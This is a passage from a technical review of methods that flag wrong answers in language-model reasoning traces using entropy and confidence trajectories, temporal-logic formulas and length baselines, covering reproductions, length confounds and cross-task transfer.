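| Original, MATH-500 | 365 of 500 | 254 of 303 (84%) | 111 of 197 (56%) |
| Reproduction, MATH-500 | 426 of 499 | 228 of 247 (92%) | 198 of 252 (79%) |

In the reproduction, the gap is nearly three times as large on MATH-500 as on GSM8K, but the rule's AUROC is lower on MATH-500. The rule catches almost all the errors on MATH-500 only because it flags almost every answer. On GSM8K, about four in five flagged answers are right, because the model makes few mistakes there.

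Cochran's reproduction gave less support for stopping early. Zhao found that the first two changes in entropy recovered 76% of the pilot's gap, but for the same model Cochran recovered 50% on GSM8K and 22% on MATH-500. These percentages understate what an early check can do, because a shorter stretch of trace has fewer chances to fail and so more traces pass. Still, much of the signal on hard problems seems to appear late in the trace.

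### The number of rises matters more than their size

The STL score of Zhao's rule is 0.01 minus the largest rise in entropy, so a flagged trace scores better when its largest rise is smaller. Both studies found that the size of this rise is a very weak guide to correctness. In Zhao's pilot, its rank correlation with correctness among flagged traces was −0.017. Cochran's eight correlations ranged from −0.144 to +0.028, and only two were statistically significant.

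The number of rises was more informative. It predicted correctness in all eight of Cochran's combinations, with correlations between −0.108 and −0.338. For Qwen2.5 on GSM8K, accuracy was 88.8% with no rises, 84.2% with one, 69.9% with two and 47.1% with three or more. Longer traces have more chances for a rise, so the count may partly measure length.

Standard STL robustness therefore keeps the less useful quantity for this rule. Mehdipour and colleagues' averaging method would also reflect the number of violations, but neither study tested it.

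The coarse entropy values may be one reason size matters so little. If five continuations agree and then one changes its answer, the entropy rises by 0.50. If a second then switches to the same new answer, it rises by only 0.17. Only one continuation changed each time, but the first rise is about three times as large.

### Does the path matter, or only the end?

Zhao argued that the shape of the entropy trajectory matters, but the total drop from first to last step doesn't. In the pilot, the correlation between total drop and correctness was only −0.06. Cochran also found almost no correlation for Qwen2.5 on GSM8K (−0.018), but a substantial one on MATH-500 (+0.414). Only two of the eight combinations met the preregistered standard for a negligible correlation, an absolute value below 0.10.

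The total drop is the first entropy minus the last, and most of its predictive power appears to come from the last entropy. By itself, the last entropy has a higher AUROC than the yes/no rule in all eight combinations, and a higher one than the number of rises in seven. The comparison with the yes/no rule is a little unfair, because a score with two values produces many ties. The number of rises has more values, so that comparison is better evidence that the final entropy matters more than the path taken to reach it.

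But the last-step entropy also has an unfair advantage. Cochran marks a trace as right if the most common of the five answers at the last measured step is right, and computes the last entropy from the same five answers. A lucky draw of answers can therefore both lower the entropy and get the trace marked as right.

Suppose that for every question, each continuation has a 60% chance of giving the right answer and a 40% chance of giving one particular wrong answer. All the questions are equally uncertain, so no monitor should be able to rank them. Yet the five answers produce this pattern:

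| Split of the five answers | Entropy | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 0 | 88% |
| 4–1 | 0.50 | 77% |
| 3–2 | 0.67 | 60% |

The last entropy would have an AUROC of about 0.62 even if it carried no information about which questions are harder. Grading an answer from a separate draw instead would give an AUROC of 0.5.

To measure the effect, Cochran reran 100 MATH-500 problems with Qwen2.5 and marked the answer in the trace. The AUROC of the last entropy fell from 0.772 to 0.698, while the number of rises stayed at 0.660 and the yes/no rule at 0.541. The last entropy still scored highest, but with only 100 problems, its lead over the number of rises could easily be due to chance. Cochran didn't keep the text of the other traces, so nobody can apply this correction to the full results.

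Two other studies avoid the shared draw. In *STEP*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used multiple-choice questions, for which a program can read each option's probability directly. After every step, they measured the probability of the option the model eventually chose. For Qwen2.5-7B, the plain average of these probabilities had an AUROC between 0.752 and 0.836 on four benchmarks. Giving more weight to later steps worked best, but it added less than 0.01 on each benchmark, so average confidence in the answer provided nearly all the discrimination.

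*REWIND* (2026) compares three summaries of next-token entropy on MATH-500. The mean had an AUROC of 0.746, the largest rise between neighbouring tokens 0.724, and the peak 0.677. The formula "entropy never rises sharply" ranks traces by the largest rise, which does help identify errors, but slightly less well than the mean.

### Cutting a trace into steps, and cutting it off

The rule depends on where the steps begin and end. Zhao looked for markers such as "Step 1:" in the text. Cochran asked the models to put each step on its own line, but the program started a new step only at a blank line. Mistral often followed the instruction without leaving blank lines, so the program treated the whole trace as a single step. Cochran excluded 14% of Mistral's GSM8K traces because they had fewer than two usable measurements.

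The mismatch affected the remaining traces too. In a check of 100 problems per model, splitting at every new line would have raised the median number of steps from 2 to 8 for Mistral and from 7 to 25 for Qwen2.5. A trace with fewer measurements has fewer chances to break the rule, which helps explain why Mistral's traces passed most often. Cochran had planned to compare different ways of dividing the traces but didn't do so.

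Length limits caused a second problem. The program stopped each main trace at 600 tokens, which cut off 36% of Qwen2.5's traces on MATH-500. Zhao's limit of 512 tokens would have cut off 45%. Unfinished traces tend to come from hard problems and to end in uncertainty, so they could create a false link between entropy and errors.

Cochran tested whether truncation explained Qwen2.5's results on MATH-500 by raising the limit to 1,280 tokens, which left only 3.2% of the traces unfinished. The accuracy gap fell only slightly, from 27.5 to 25.4 points, and the correlation between total drop and correctness rose slightly, so truncation doesn't explain the results.

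It may still distort the last entropy. When a trace is complete, the model usually adds nothing after the final step, so the program gets no answers from that step and uses the measurement before it. In the 100-problem check, this happened in 65 of the 67 complete traces and in none of the 33 unfinished ones. "Last-step entropy" is therefore usually measured before the answer in complete traces, but at the cut-off point in unfinished ones.

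### What went wrong with the distilled model?

The rule is nearly useless on the distilled reasoning model. Only 17 of its 1,319 traces passed on GSM8K, and 3 of 500 on MATH-500, so a monitor that withheld every flagged answer would withhold about 99% of the model's answers. The number of rises still weakly predicted correctness, with AUROCs of 0.562 and 0.599.

The model's traces were long, so most reached Cochran's limit of eight steps and had many chances to fail. They also hit the token limit. In a sample of 50 MATH-500 problems, more than half were unfinished at 600 tokens, and 22% still were at 4,096.

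The grading of this model's answers looks unreliable. The model scored only 34% on GSM8K, far below its usual level. Cochran blames the 600-token limit, but that limit cut off fewer than one in five traces in the 50-problem GSM8K sample. Even if every unfinished trace was wrong, the finished ones would have scored only about 40%.

The 150-token limit on continuations may be another cause. On GSM8K, the program takes the last number in a continuation as the answer, so if the model is still reasoning when it reaches the limit, the program may record an intermediate result. That would lower the measured accuracy and make the entropy fluctuate from step to step. The high AUROCs of the last entropy on this model, 0.812 and 0.786, may therefore partly reflect whether the model had finished rather than whether its reasoning was sound.

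Cochran's result shows that settings chosen for short, tidy solutions can fail on long traces. Cochran tested only one distilled model, so the rule may still work on other distilled models.

### Learning the shape instead of fixing a rule

Grünefeld and colleagues used classifiers to determine which parts of the trajectory matter. They trained a separate classifier for each model and dataset and tested it on held-out traces. Each classifier received 30 features: the early, middle and late means, the slope and the fit for three measures of uncertainty, each applied to both the next token and the final answer.

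With logistic regression, the AUROC on GSM8K ranged from 0.727 to 0.807 across five models. On ProntoQA, a set of small logic problems, the results varied much more:

| Model | Size, billion parameters | GSM8K | ProntoQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8 | 0.783 | 0.799 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 | 0.758 | 0.550 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.807 | 0.519 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill | 1.5 | 0.786 | 0.672 |
| Qwen 3 | 0.6 | 0.727 | 0.657 |

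The best model on GSM8K is close to chance on ProntoQA, even though its classifier was trained on ProntoQA traces. A mismatch between a classifier fitted to mathematics and logic problems therefore can't fully explain the poor result. Small models may partly guess on these problems, which would make right and wrong traces look much the same.

The GSM8K results don't show how much the slope contributes. Grünefeld and colleagues found that the classifier put more weight on the slope and fit as traces got longer. But a logistic regression can get most of the slope's information by subtracting the early mean from the late mean, so the weights can't separate the slope's contribution from that of the means. A better test would remove the slope and fit, then measure how far the AUROC falls.

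The paper also reports an AUROC of up to 0.801 from the first 300 tokens alone, which looks promising for early stopping. But for models that write short solutions, 300 tokens may be most of the trace. In Zhao's pilot, a larger Qwen2.5 model averaged only 235 tokens per GSM8K trace.

A small neural network can learn the shape of uncertainty without hand-made features. Liu, Liu and Ran (2026), in *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, trained one only on confidence values, using the measure from *Deep Think with Confidence*. They sampled 128 traces for each of 1,200 questions per benchmark. They kept all the traces from one question in the same part of the data, so the network couldn't do well by recognising questions from its training.

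The network separated correct from incorrect traces better than the average confidence over the end of the trace did. A 64-token window was generally most informative near the end of the trace, which agrees with Cochran's results for the last step. But the paper shows the AUROCs only in graphs and doesn't control for trace length. The network may also detect which questions are hard instead of which traces went wrong.

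Voting is a better test of the second possibility because it compares traces from the same question. Weighting each trace's vote by the network's score raised accuracy on GSM8K from 93.3% to 94.1%, a gain of about two questions out of 300. The gains on the other two benchmarks were also about two questions or fewer. Majority voting is already accurate enough to leave little room for improvement, but the result is weak evidence that the network can pick out the good traces for a given question.

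### Why should falling entropy mean a better answer?

A fall in entropy can mean that a model is settling on a wrong answer. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 and two wrong answers 0.3 each. After another step, it gives one wrong answer 0.9 and the other two answers 0.05 each. Its entropy falls from 1.09 to 0.39, and its chance of being right falls from 40% to 5%.

Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026), in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, state what has to be true for falling entropy to be a good sign. Among the steps that lower the entropy, the logarithm of the right answer's probability must rise on average:

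E[ log p(right answer after step k) − log p(right answer before step k) | entropy falls at step k ] > 0

Individual steps can still be misleading. The authors prove that falling entropy doesn't guarantee this condition, and argue that whether it holds depends on training. Predicting ordinary text teaches a model which continuations are likely, whether or not they are correct. Training on worked solutions that end in right answers links the reasoning to the truth, and rewarding right answers should strengthen that link. Rewarding drops in entropy, as *ERR+* (2026) does, does not necessarily strengthen it.

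To test this account, they sampled answers at points along each trace and correlated the entropy with the negative log-probability of the right answer. A positive correlation means that as the model becomes more certain, it tends to give the right answer a higher probability. They tested sixteen models on four benchmarks, including GSM8K and algebra problems from MATH. The table shows five of the models.

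| Model | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | −0.32 | −0.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, base | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instruction-tuned | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distilled | 0.80 | −0.77 |

Instruction tuning raised the correlation in most of the pairs compared. After training on GSM8K solutions, a small base model, Gemma-2-2B, went from a negative to a positive correlation on new GSM8K problems. This is evidence that training helps cause the correlation, at least on problems similar to the training data. The correlations were lower on MATH, especially for small models, which fits the idea that the link weakens when problems are too hard.

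The distilled model's −0.77 on MATH should be interpreted cautiously because the experiment limited generation to 600 tokens and put all unusable outputs into a single "no answer" category. If many continuations reached the limit before giving an answer, they would all count as the same answer. Entropy would then fall while the correct answer's share shrank, even if the model was still reasoning well.

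A negative correlation also doesn't rule out a useful monitor, because it describes how one trace develops, while a monitor compares different traces. If a model fails most problems, entropy may usually fall as the model approaches a wrong answer, but the few correct traces could still end with lower entropy than the wrong ones.

Entropy curves have another limit that training can't remove. In *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026) prove that two traces can have the same entropy at every step even though their most likely answers differ. Suppose the answer could be 12 or 18. In one trace, the probability of 12 goes from 0.8 to 0.5 and back to 0.8. In another, it goes from 0.8 to 0.5 to 0.2, so 18 becomes the more likely answer. Both traces have entropies of 0.50, 0.69 and 0.50, so any rule based on entropy alone gives them the same score.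 Zhao's program already samples answers after each step, so it could also check, without further sampling, whether the most common one has changed.

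## Is the monitor mostly measuring how long the trace is?

A formula that must hold at every step is harder to satisfy on a longer trace. Suppose each step has a 2% chance of a sharp dip in confidence, whether the answer is right or wrong. The rule "no dip ever" then holds for 82% of traces with 10 steps (0.98¹⁰), 36% of those with 50 and 13% of those with 100. Traces with wrong answers tend to be longer, so the rule appears to detect errors even though the chance of a dip at each step is unrelated to whether the answer is wrong.

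If every right trace had 10 steps and every wrong one had 50, this rule would have an AUROC of 0.73. The robustness score, which depends on the lowest confidence in the trace, would have an AUROC of 0.83 if confidences in both groups came from the same distribution. Each of the 60 steps in a right trace and a wrong one would then be equally likely to have the lowest confidence, so the lowest would be in the wrong trace 50 times out of 60. Counting the steps would separate the two groups perfectly.

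"Eventually" formulas have the opposite bias and favor longer traces. If each step has a 2% chance of reaching some very high confidence, "eventually very high" holds for 18% of 10-step traces and 87% of 100-step traces. A program that mines for differences between right and wrong traces can exploit either effect. Neither STL study by Mao and colleagues includes a length baseline, so the best evidence comes from a closely related method.

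### DeepConf as an "always" formula

The related method is DeepConf, the name Fu and colleagues gave to the technique in *Deep Think with Confidence*. One of its scores averages token confidence over a sliding window, usually of 2,048 tokens, and keeps the lowest average. If g(t) is the average over the window ending at token t, then:

DeepConf score = min g(t)

Robustness of □(g ≥ c) = min g(t) − c

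The constant c doesn't affect the ranking, so testing this DeepConf score also tests the STL formula "windowed confidence is always at least c". Mao and colleagues use the probability of the chosen token instead, and their steps are usually much shorter than 2,048 tokens, so DeepConf results don't carry over exactly to their formulas.

Fu and colleagues tested DeepConf on five models with 8 to 120 billion parameters. For each question, they sampled 512 traces, kept the 10% with the highest scores, and chose the answer by a majority vote weighted by score. The table compares this method with an unweighted majority vote of all 512 traces.

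| Model | Benchmark | Majority vote | DeepConf, top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B | HMMT 2025 | 69.6% | 79.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2024 | 85.3% | 90.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | AIME 2025 | 97.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2025 | 82.6% | 77.9% |
| Average of 23 combinations | | 83.0% | 84.4% |

In a comparison limited to mathematics competitions, accuracy rose in 12 of 20 combinations and fell in 8. The paper attributes the drops to questions where the model was confident in a wrong answer. Ranking traces by mean confidence gave an average accuracy of 83.9%, and ranking them by minimum confidence raised it by half a percentage point. DeepConf's early stopping, combined with a rule that ends sampling once the votes agree, used 43 to 84% fewer tokens than the full vote, usually with similar or better accuracy.

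Fu and colleagues compared many summaries of confidence with each other, but not with keeping the shortest tenth of the traces. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from confidence rather than length.

### Ranking traces by length

*Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (Mallappa, 2026) tested length directly. It used a distilled reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters and sampled 16 traces for each of 200 MATH500 and 300 GSM8K problems, 8,000 in all. It computed the AUROC separately for each problem and averaged the results, so a score that only tracked problem difficulty couldn't get a high AUROC. It excluded traces that hit the limit of 8,192 tokens before answering from the AUROC.

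Mallappa also removed the effect of length from the scores. For each problem, Mallappa subtracted the average score from the scores and the average log length from the logarithms of the trace lengths. Mallappa then fitted one straight line to all the problems together to predict score from length, and ranked the traces by actual score minus predicted score.

| Ranking | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
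| Shortest trace first | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| DeepConf score | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| DeepConf score, length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

Trace length was clearly better than the DeepConf score at flagging unreliable conclusions on MATH500, and about as good on GSM8K. With the effect of length removed, the DeepConf score was indistinguishable from guessing on both benchmarks.

The GSM8K figures are a weaker test of the "always" formula than they look, because three quarters of the answered traces were shorter than 2,048 tokens. A trace that short has only one window, so its DeepConf score is just its mean confidence. On MATH500, 44% of the answered traces were this short.

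Shorter windows, which are closer in scale to a reasoning step, did better on MATH500. The best was a running average that gives most weight to roughly the last 256 tokens. Its AUROC was 0.684, still below the 0.715 from trace length.

### Why the minimum falls as a trace grows

Averaging over many tokens should make the minimum less sensitive to chance dips. If token confidences were independent, averaging 2,048 of them would reduce their random variation by a factor of about 45 (the square root of 2,048). The smoothed signal would be almost flat, and its minimum would hardly depend on the trace's length.

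But confidence in real traces drifts slowly. Mallappa split the signal by frequency and found that slow fluctuations were much stronger than fast ones, roughly as in a 1/f signal. Averaging removes the fast fluctuations and keeps the slow ones, so the smoothed signal still drifts, and a longer trace gives it more time to reach a new low.

To test this explanation, Mallappa took traces of at least 6,144 tokens and compared the lowest window score in the first 2,048 tokens with the lowest in the first 6,144. The lowest score fell by 0.74 on MATH500 and 0.40 on GSM8K. Because both values come from the same trace, differences between right and wrong traces can't explain the drop.

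Mallappa then repeated the measurement on two kinds of altered signal. Shuffling the tokens' confidence values destroys the slow drift, and it reduced the fall to 0.15. Phase randomising shifts each wave in the signal by a random amount but keeps its strength, which preserves the drift while scrambling where the peaks and dips occur. The score then fell by 1.10 and 0.75, more than in the real traces. Slow drift is therefore enough to produce the fall without any breakdown in the reasoning.

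Comparing the minimum with the mean supports this explanation. Among correct MATH500 traces, the rank correlation with length was −0.50 for the DeepConf score but only −0.08 for mean confidence. On GSM8K, however, mean confidence also fell with length (−0.50), so averaging doesn't always avoid the problem.

### A weak signal in the fast fluctuations

Some differences between right and wrong traces remain after controlling for length. Wrong traces had more jitter, meaning fluctuations that repeat every two to three tokens. After controlling for length, a score based only on jitter had an AUROC of 0.554 on MATH500 and 0.549 on GSM8K, though the GSM8K interval, 0.494 to 0.599, includes chance level (0.5). Combining this score with length didn't rank traces better than length alone on either benchmark.

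A stepwise STL monitor would probably miss this signal anyway, because averaging over a sentence of 20 tokens removes most fluctuations that last two or three tokens. A formula would have to use the confidence of individual tokens to detect jitter.

The audit also found that sharp drops in confidence had the same shape in right and wrong traces. Confidence fell at words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", by about 1.3 standard deviations on MATH500, and recovered over about 50 tokens. Wrong MATH500 traces contained more of these words, with 6.7 per thousand tokens compared with 5.8 in right traces. A rule against any sharp drop would therefore penalize useful second thoughts as well as harmful hesitation.

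Mallappa's results come from one small model, and only 31 MATH500 problems had both right and wrong answers to compare. The 95% interval for the length-removed score runs from 0.372 to 0.607, so a modest signal is still possible. Mallappa also found that no confidence score consistently improved a majority vote, but MATH500 left almost no room for improvement. The vote was right on 92.0% of the problems, and only 92.5% had any right answer among the 16 traces, so perfect selection would have gained one problem in 200. Mallappa accepts that confidence filtering may still work for the larger models and harder problems on which Fu and colleagues reported their gains.

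### Does confidence add anything in larger models?

Length is a strong signal in larger models too, at least on open-ended mathematics. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, collected 74,944 answers from six models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, two of which ran both with and without a reasoning mode. On MATH-500, length alone had an AUROC between 0.838 and 0.929. This is higher than Mallappa's figures, probably because Althoubi's compare answers to different questions, and harder questions lead to both longer traces and more mistakes.

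The AUROC of trace length depends heavily on the answer format. It ranged from 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended mathematics but from 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple-choice questions. Mao and colleagues used questions with a fixed set of possible answers, so length may be a weaker baseline there. Even so, their full monitor's AUROCs range from 0.519 to 0.836, and length could plausibly match many of them.

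Althoubi found that trace length was a worse predictor outside MATH-500 in all eight set-ups, with AUROC falling by 0.079 to 0.220. A monitor that mainly measures length could lose accuracy in the same way. But about three quarters of the problems in the other benchmarks were multiple-choice, so much of the drop may come from the change of format. The highest AUROC in the study, 0.965, was on problems from AMC, a mathematics competition, not on MATH-500.

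A signal can also measure length without appearing to. For one model on MATH-500, counting words such as "maybe", "wait" and "perhaps" gave an AUROC of 0.807. After Althoubi removed the effect of length, the AUROC fell to 0.474, slightly worse than guessing. The same could happen to any monitor that counts events in a trace, such as rises in entropy.

Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence, in *U-Space*, that confidence measures more than trace length. They tested three newer models, including Gemma 4 (31 billion parameters) and Qwen3.5 (27 billion), on four benchmarks. To control for length, they sorted the traces into ten groups by token count, computed the AUROC within each group and averaged the results. The table shows averages over the three models.

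| Score | AUROC, all traces | AUROC, similar lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Length alone | 0.686 | 0.524 |
| Mean confidence, DeepConf's measure | 0.678 | 0.660 |
| Mean entropy | 0.673 | 0.658 |
| Highest entropy of any token | 0.677 | 0.627 |

Length was the best of these four scores when the traces varied freely in length, but it was nearly useless when they didn't. The two averages did almost as well in the second case as in the first. This contradicts any general claim that token confidence only measures length.

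The row for highest entropy is the most relevant to temporal logic because it tests the formula "entropy is always at most c" on single tokens. Its score fell by 0.050 after the control for length, compared with 0.015 for mean entropy. An "always" formula can therefore retain some information about errors, but in these tests it depended more on length than the mean did and was worse at distinguishing errors once length was fixed.

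The difference from Mallappa's result may come from the models, but the comparisons also differ. Braun and colleagues compare answers to different questions, so a score can do well by detecting hard questions even when the traces are equally long. Detecting hard questions is useful for deciding which answers to send to a teacher. Mallappa tested choosing between several traces for the same question, where it doesn't help.

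Braun and colleagues also lengthened traces artificially. They used 24 easy questions, such as "What color is snow?", that Gemma 4 could answer without reasoning. They filled the reasoning section with up to 20,000 tokens of counting ("1, 2, 3, …") and checked that the model still gave the same answer. Scores that add up the uncertainty of every token rose with the length of the filler. Scores that average the uncertainty moved towards the value for counting, which is easy to predict, so the padded traces looked more certain although the answer hadn't changed.

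Padding should affect a minimum differently, because a run of easy tokens can't raise it. The padding test shows a weakness of averages that "always" formulas largely avoid, but it doesn't reproduce the slow drift that lowers the minimum in real reasoning.

### Can adjustment or a fixed window solve the problem?

Even if the monitor's score correlates with trace length, it may still predict correctness after an adjustment for length. A partial correlation, for example, measures the relationship between score and correctness after subtracting what length predicts about each. If it stays clearly above zero, the score probably contains information about correctness that length doesn't.

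The usual adjustment for length assumes a straight-line relationship, so it can fail to remove all of length's effect. Althoubi adjusts ranks instead of raw values, which allows for any relationship that consistently rises or falls. Adjusting for tokens may also fail to adjust for steps. One 2,000-token trace could have 20 steps and another 80, which gives the second four times as many chances to violate an "always" formula.

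Adjusting for length can also remove too much. Getting stuck may cause a model both to lose confidence and to write more, in which case the adjustment removes part of a real warning sign. A score that falls to chance after adjustment may still detect errors, but it offers no advantage over counting tokens, which requires no access to probabilities. A score that stays above chance is not necessarily useful either, as the jitter in Mallappa's traces shows.

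Another response is to change the formula. A time bound such as "no dip in the first ten steps" gives every trace of at least ten steps the same number of chances to fail. Allowing a certain share of dips instead reverses the bias. The table uses the 2% chance of a dip from the start of this section.

| Steps in the trace | No dip ever | No dip in the first ten steps | Dips in at most 5% of steps |
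|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| 50 | 36% | 82% | 92% |
| 100 | 13% | 82% | 98% |

The rule that limits the share of steps with dips favours long traces. One dip is 10% of a ten-step trace, which is enough to break the rule, while a 100-step trace can have five dips and still pass.

Liu and colleagues, using the same model as Mallappa, found that fixed 64-token windows contain information about correctness, especially near the end of the trace. They also compared the first and last parts of each trace at matched lengths, and the last part usually did better. Because the lengths were fixed or matched, the number of chances to fail can't explain these results.

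A fixed window can still reflect length indirectly, because long traces may have lower confidence throughout, as they did among correct GSM8K traces in Mallappa's study. The most informative windows also come too late to save much computation. When Fu and colleagues selected traces by confidence in the first tenth of the text, average accuracy was 81.9%, below the 83.0% of a plain majority vote.

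Some templates in *Confidence over Time* already have bounded windows, such as those for high confidence at the start or end. "Always high" and "never a sharp drop" cover the whole trace, so they are fully exposed to the length problem. The full monitor has a further risk because its network sets the time windows from a summary of the trajectory. It could learn to set wider windows for longer traces, which would make the score depend on length again.

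### What would a fair test include?

An evaluation should at least report the AUROC of length alone, in both tokens and steps, next to the monitor's. Mallappa and Althoubi both recommend a length baseline. A stricter test compares a classifier that uses only length with one that also uses the STL scores, both trained on the same labelled answers and tested on new questions. If the STL scores don't improve its predictions, the formulas may still describe the traces, but they aren't needed to flag errors.

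The test should also report results within groups of traces of similar length and, where a question has several traces, within that question. Unfinished traces need separate treatment. In Mallappa's MATH500 run, 17.7% of traces hit the token limit and were counted as wrong, so a monitor could score well just by detecting them.

For temporal logic in particular, one could shuffle the steps of each trace and score it again. A monitor that performs equally well on shuffled traces isn't using the order of the steps. An "always at least 0.7" formula over the whole trace would fail this test because step order doesn't affect its result, but a formula about drops or recovery might pass.

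Such a test would need far more data than the MATH500 part of the audit. With 96 usable GSM8K problems, Mallappa's AUROC after removing length had a margin of error of about 0.056. Reducing that margin to 0.03 would take roughly 330 problems with both right and wrong traces, and the STL monitor's gains over the mean were often smaller than 0.03.

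## Do the formulas carry over to other tasks and models?

A monitor has three parts that could carry over to a new task: the structure of its formulas, their thresholds, and the conversion of scores into probabilities. In the one direct test, formulas mined on one benchmark ranked answers on three others almost as well as formulas mined on those benchmarks, but the probabilities derived from the scores were often badly wrong.

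An invented example shows how one part of a formula can carry over to a new task while another does not. Suppose a monitor uses the formula "confidence is always at least 0.7". On the original task, the lowest stepwise confidence in a trace averages 0.75 for right answers and 0.65 for wrong ones, and both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 0.1. On a new task, the lowest confidence in every trace is 0.15 lower.

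| Task | Threshold | Right answers flagged | Wrong answers flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | 31% | 69% | 0.76 |
| New | 0.70 | 84% | 98% | 0.76 |
| New | 0.55 | 31% | 69% | 0.76 |

The structure works equally well on both tasks, but the old threshold flags almost everything on the new one.

Probabilities can be wrong even when the structure and threshold both fit. Suppose the scores of right and wrong answers don't change, but the model's accuracy falls from 70% to 30%. A score that used to mean an 80% chance of being right now means a 42% chance. Before the drop, the model's overall odds of being right on the task were 7 to 3, and the evidence from the trace multiplied them by 1.71 to give 4 to 1. With overall odds of 3 to 7, the same evidence gives 0.73 to 1.

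### Do failures look alike on every task?

In *Confidence over Time*, Mao and colleagues mined formulas separately on four benchmarks and measured how much the sets overlapped. They used the Jaccard index, which divides the number of formulas two sets share by the total number of distinct formulas in them. Two sets of five formulas have an index of 4/6, or 0.67, if they share four formulas, and 3/7, or 0.43, if they share three.

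| Model | Overlap, right-answer formulas | Overlap, wrong-answer formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.473 | 0.811 |
| Gemma | 0.549 | 0.789 |
| Llama | 0.532 | 0.744 |

The paper concludes that confidence patterns in failed reasoning are similar on every task, while those in successful reasoning vary more by task. The same is true across the individual tasks within Big-Bench Hard (BBH).

This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the formulas. Three of the four representative wrong-answer patterns negate right-answer ones, so if "eventually low" separates right answers from wrong ones on every task, "always high" must do so equally well. If a search keeps the first on every task but the second only on some, that does not show a difference between failure and success. The asymmetry must come from formulas with no negated counterpart, such as high confidence at the start, or from how the search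 fits, selects and combines its candidates.

The paper also doesn't report how much overlap to expect by chance. If a program picked five templates at random for each of two tasks, the expected overlap index would be 0.23 with 14 templates to choose from, 0.47 with eight and 0.72 with six. A small difference between the sizes of the two template pools could therefore produce an asymmetry about as large as the reported one. This calculation doesn't show that it did, because the real search isn't random and also includes compound formulas. The asymmetry appears in all three models, but that doesn't rule out this explanation, because all three share the same library and search procedure.

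The overlap between formulas found on two samples from the same task would also be a useful comparison, because the search may pick different formulas even when the task stays the same.

### Reusing formulas from another benchmark

Performance on a new task tests transfer more directly than overlap does. Mao and colleagues applied the formulas they had mined on BBH to the other three benchmarks, first using all the formulas and then only the wrong-answer ones. The table compares both versions with formulas mined on the test benchmark itself ("own"), all without the hypernetwork.

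| Model | Benchmark | ECE, all BBH | ECE, wrong only | ECE, own | AUROC, all BBH | AUROC, wrong only | AUROC, own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | SciQ | 0.506 | 0.176 | 0.005 | 0.502 | 0.509 | 0.501 |
| Qwen3 | CLadder | 0.258 | 0.084 | 0.057 | 0.685 | 0.713 | 0.719 |
| Qwen3 | Gaokao | 0.354 | 0.146 | 0.082 | 0.737 | 0.731 | 0.749 |
| Gemma | SciQ | 0.142 | 0.059 | 0.056 | 0.583 | 0.584 | 0.580 |
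| Gemma | CLadder | 0.064 | 0.038 | 0.042 | 0.612 | 0.626 | 0.646 |
| Gemma | Gaokao | 0.203 | 0.157 | 0.122 | 0.832 | 0.825 | 0.832 |
| Llama | SciQ | 0.064 | 0.059 | 0.058 | 0.571 | 0.563 | 0.554 |
| Llama | CLadder | 0.125 | 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.504 | 0.512 | 0.513 |
| Llama | Gaokao | 0.077 | 0.106 | 0.104 | 0.549 | 0.547 | 0.555 |
| Average | | 0.199 | 0.093 | 0.060 | 0.619 | 0.623 | 0.628 |

Using all the BBH formulas more than triples the average ECE but lowers AUROC by only 0.009. Ranking ability was already weak, however. On the same nine combinations, the mean token probability has an average AUROC of 0.621 and needs no mining on any task. The borrowed formulas therefore do no better than the simple score they were meant to improve on.

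The paper reports that the wrong-answer formulas consistently outperform the full set. They have a lower ECE in eight of the nine combinations and a lower Brier score in seven, but a higher AUROC in only five. On Gaokao mathematics, their AUROC is lower for all three models. Most AUROC differences are also smaller than the variation between folds. The clearest exception is Qwen3 on CLadder, where dropping the right-answer formulas raises the AUROC by 0.028. The wrong-answer formulas mainly improve calibration, so their advantage is weak evidence that failure patterns are better at finding errors on new tasks.

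In the worst calibration result, Qwen3 on SciQ, the monitor seems to give every answer about the same confidence, which is far too low. The BBH formulas have an ECE of 0.506 and a Brier score of 0.283. If the model is right about 97.5% of the time, as its other SciQ scores suggest, a monitor that gave every answer a confidence of 0.47 would have nearly the same scores, with an ECE of about 0.506 and a Brier score of 0.28.

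The paper doesn't specify which fitted numbers it carried over with the formulas. Refitting the offset on SciQ would have removed most of this error, so the conversion to probabilities probably came from BBH too. A cleaner experiment would reuse the formulas' structure alone, then the structure with its thresholds, and then the whole monitor. It would also learn formulas from other datasets. The paper used only BBH, whose formulas may transfer unusually well because it mixes many kinds of task.

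### Does ranking always travel better than calibration?

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2026) found the same split with a related method in *TRACE*. They summarised the token uncertainty of each answer by features such as its mean entropy, its slope and the answer's length. They then trained a logistic regression on these features from three tasks and tested it on a fourth. The table compares this with training on labelled answers from the test task.

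| Test task | Brier, own labels | Brier, other tasks' labels | AUROC, own labels | AUROC, other tasks' labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLQA (multilingual questions) | 0.173 | 0.347 | 0.803 | 0.814 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 0.124 | 0.140 | 0.864 | 0.842 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0.160 | 0.169 | 0.847 | 0.832 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.091 | 0.212 | 0.654 | 0.659 |

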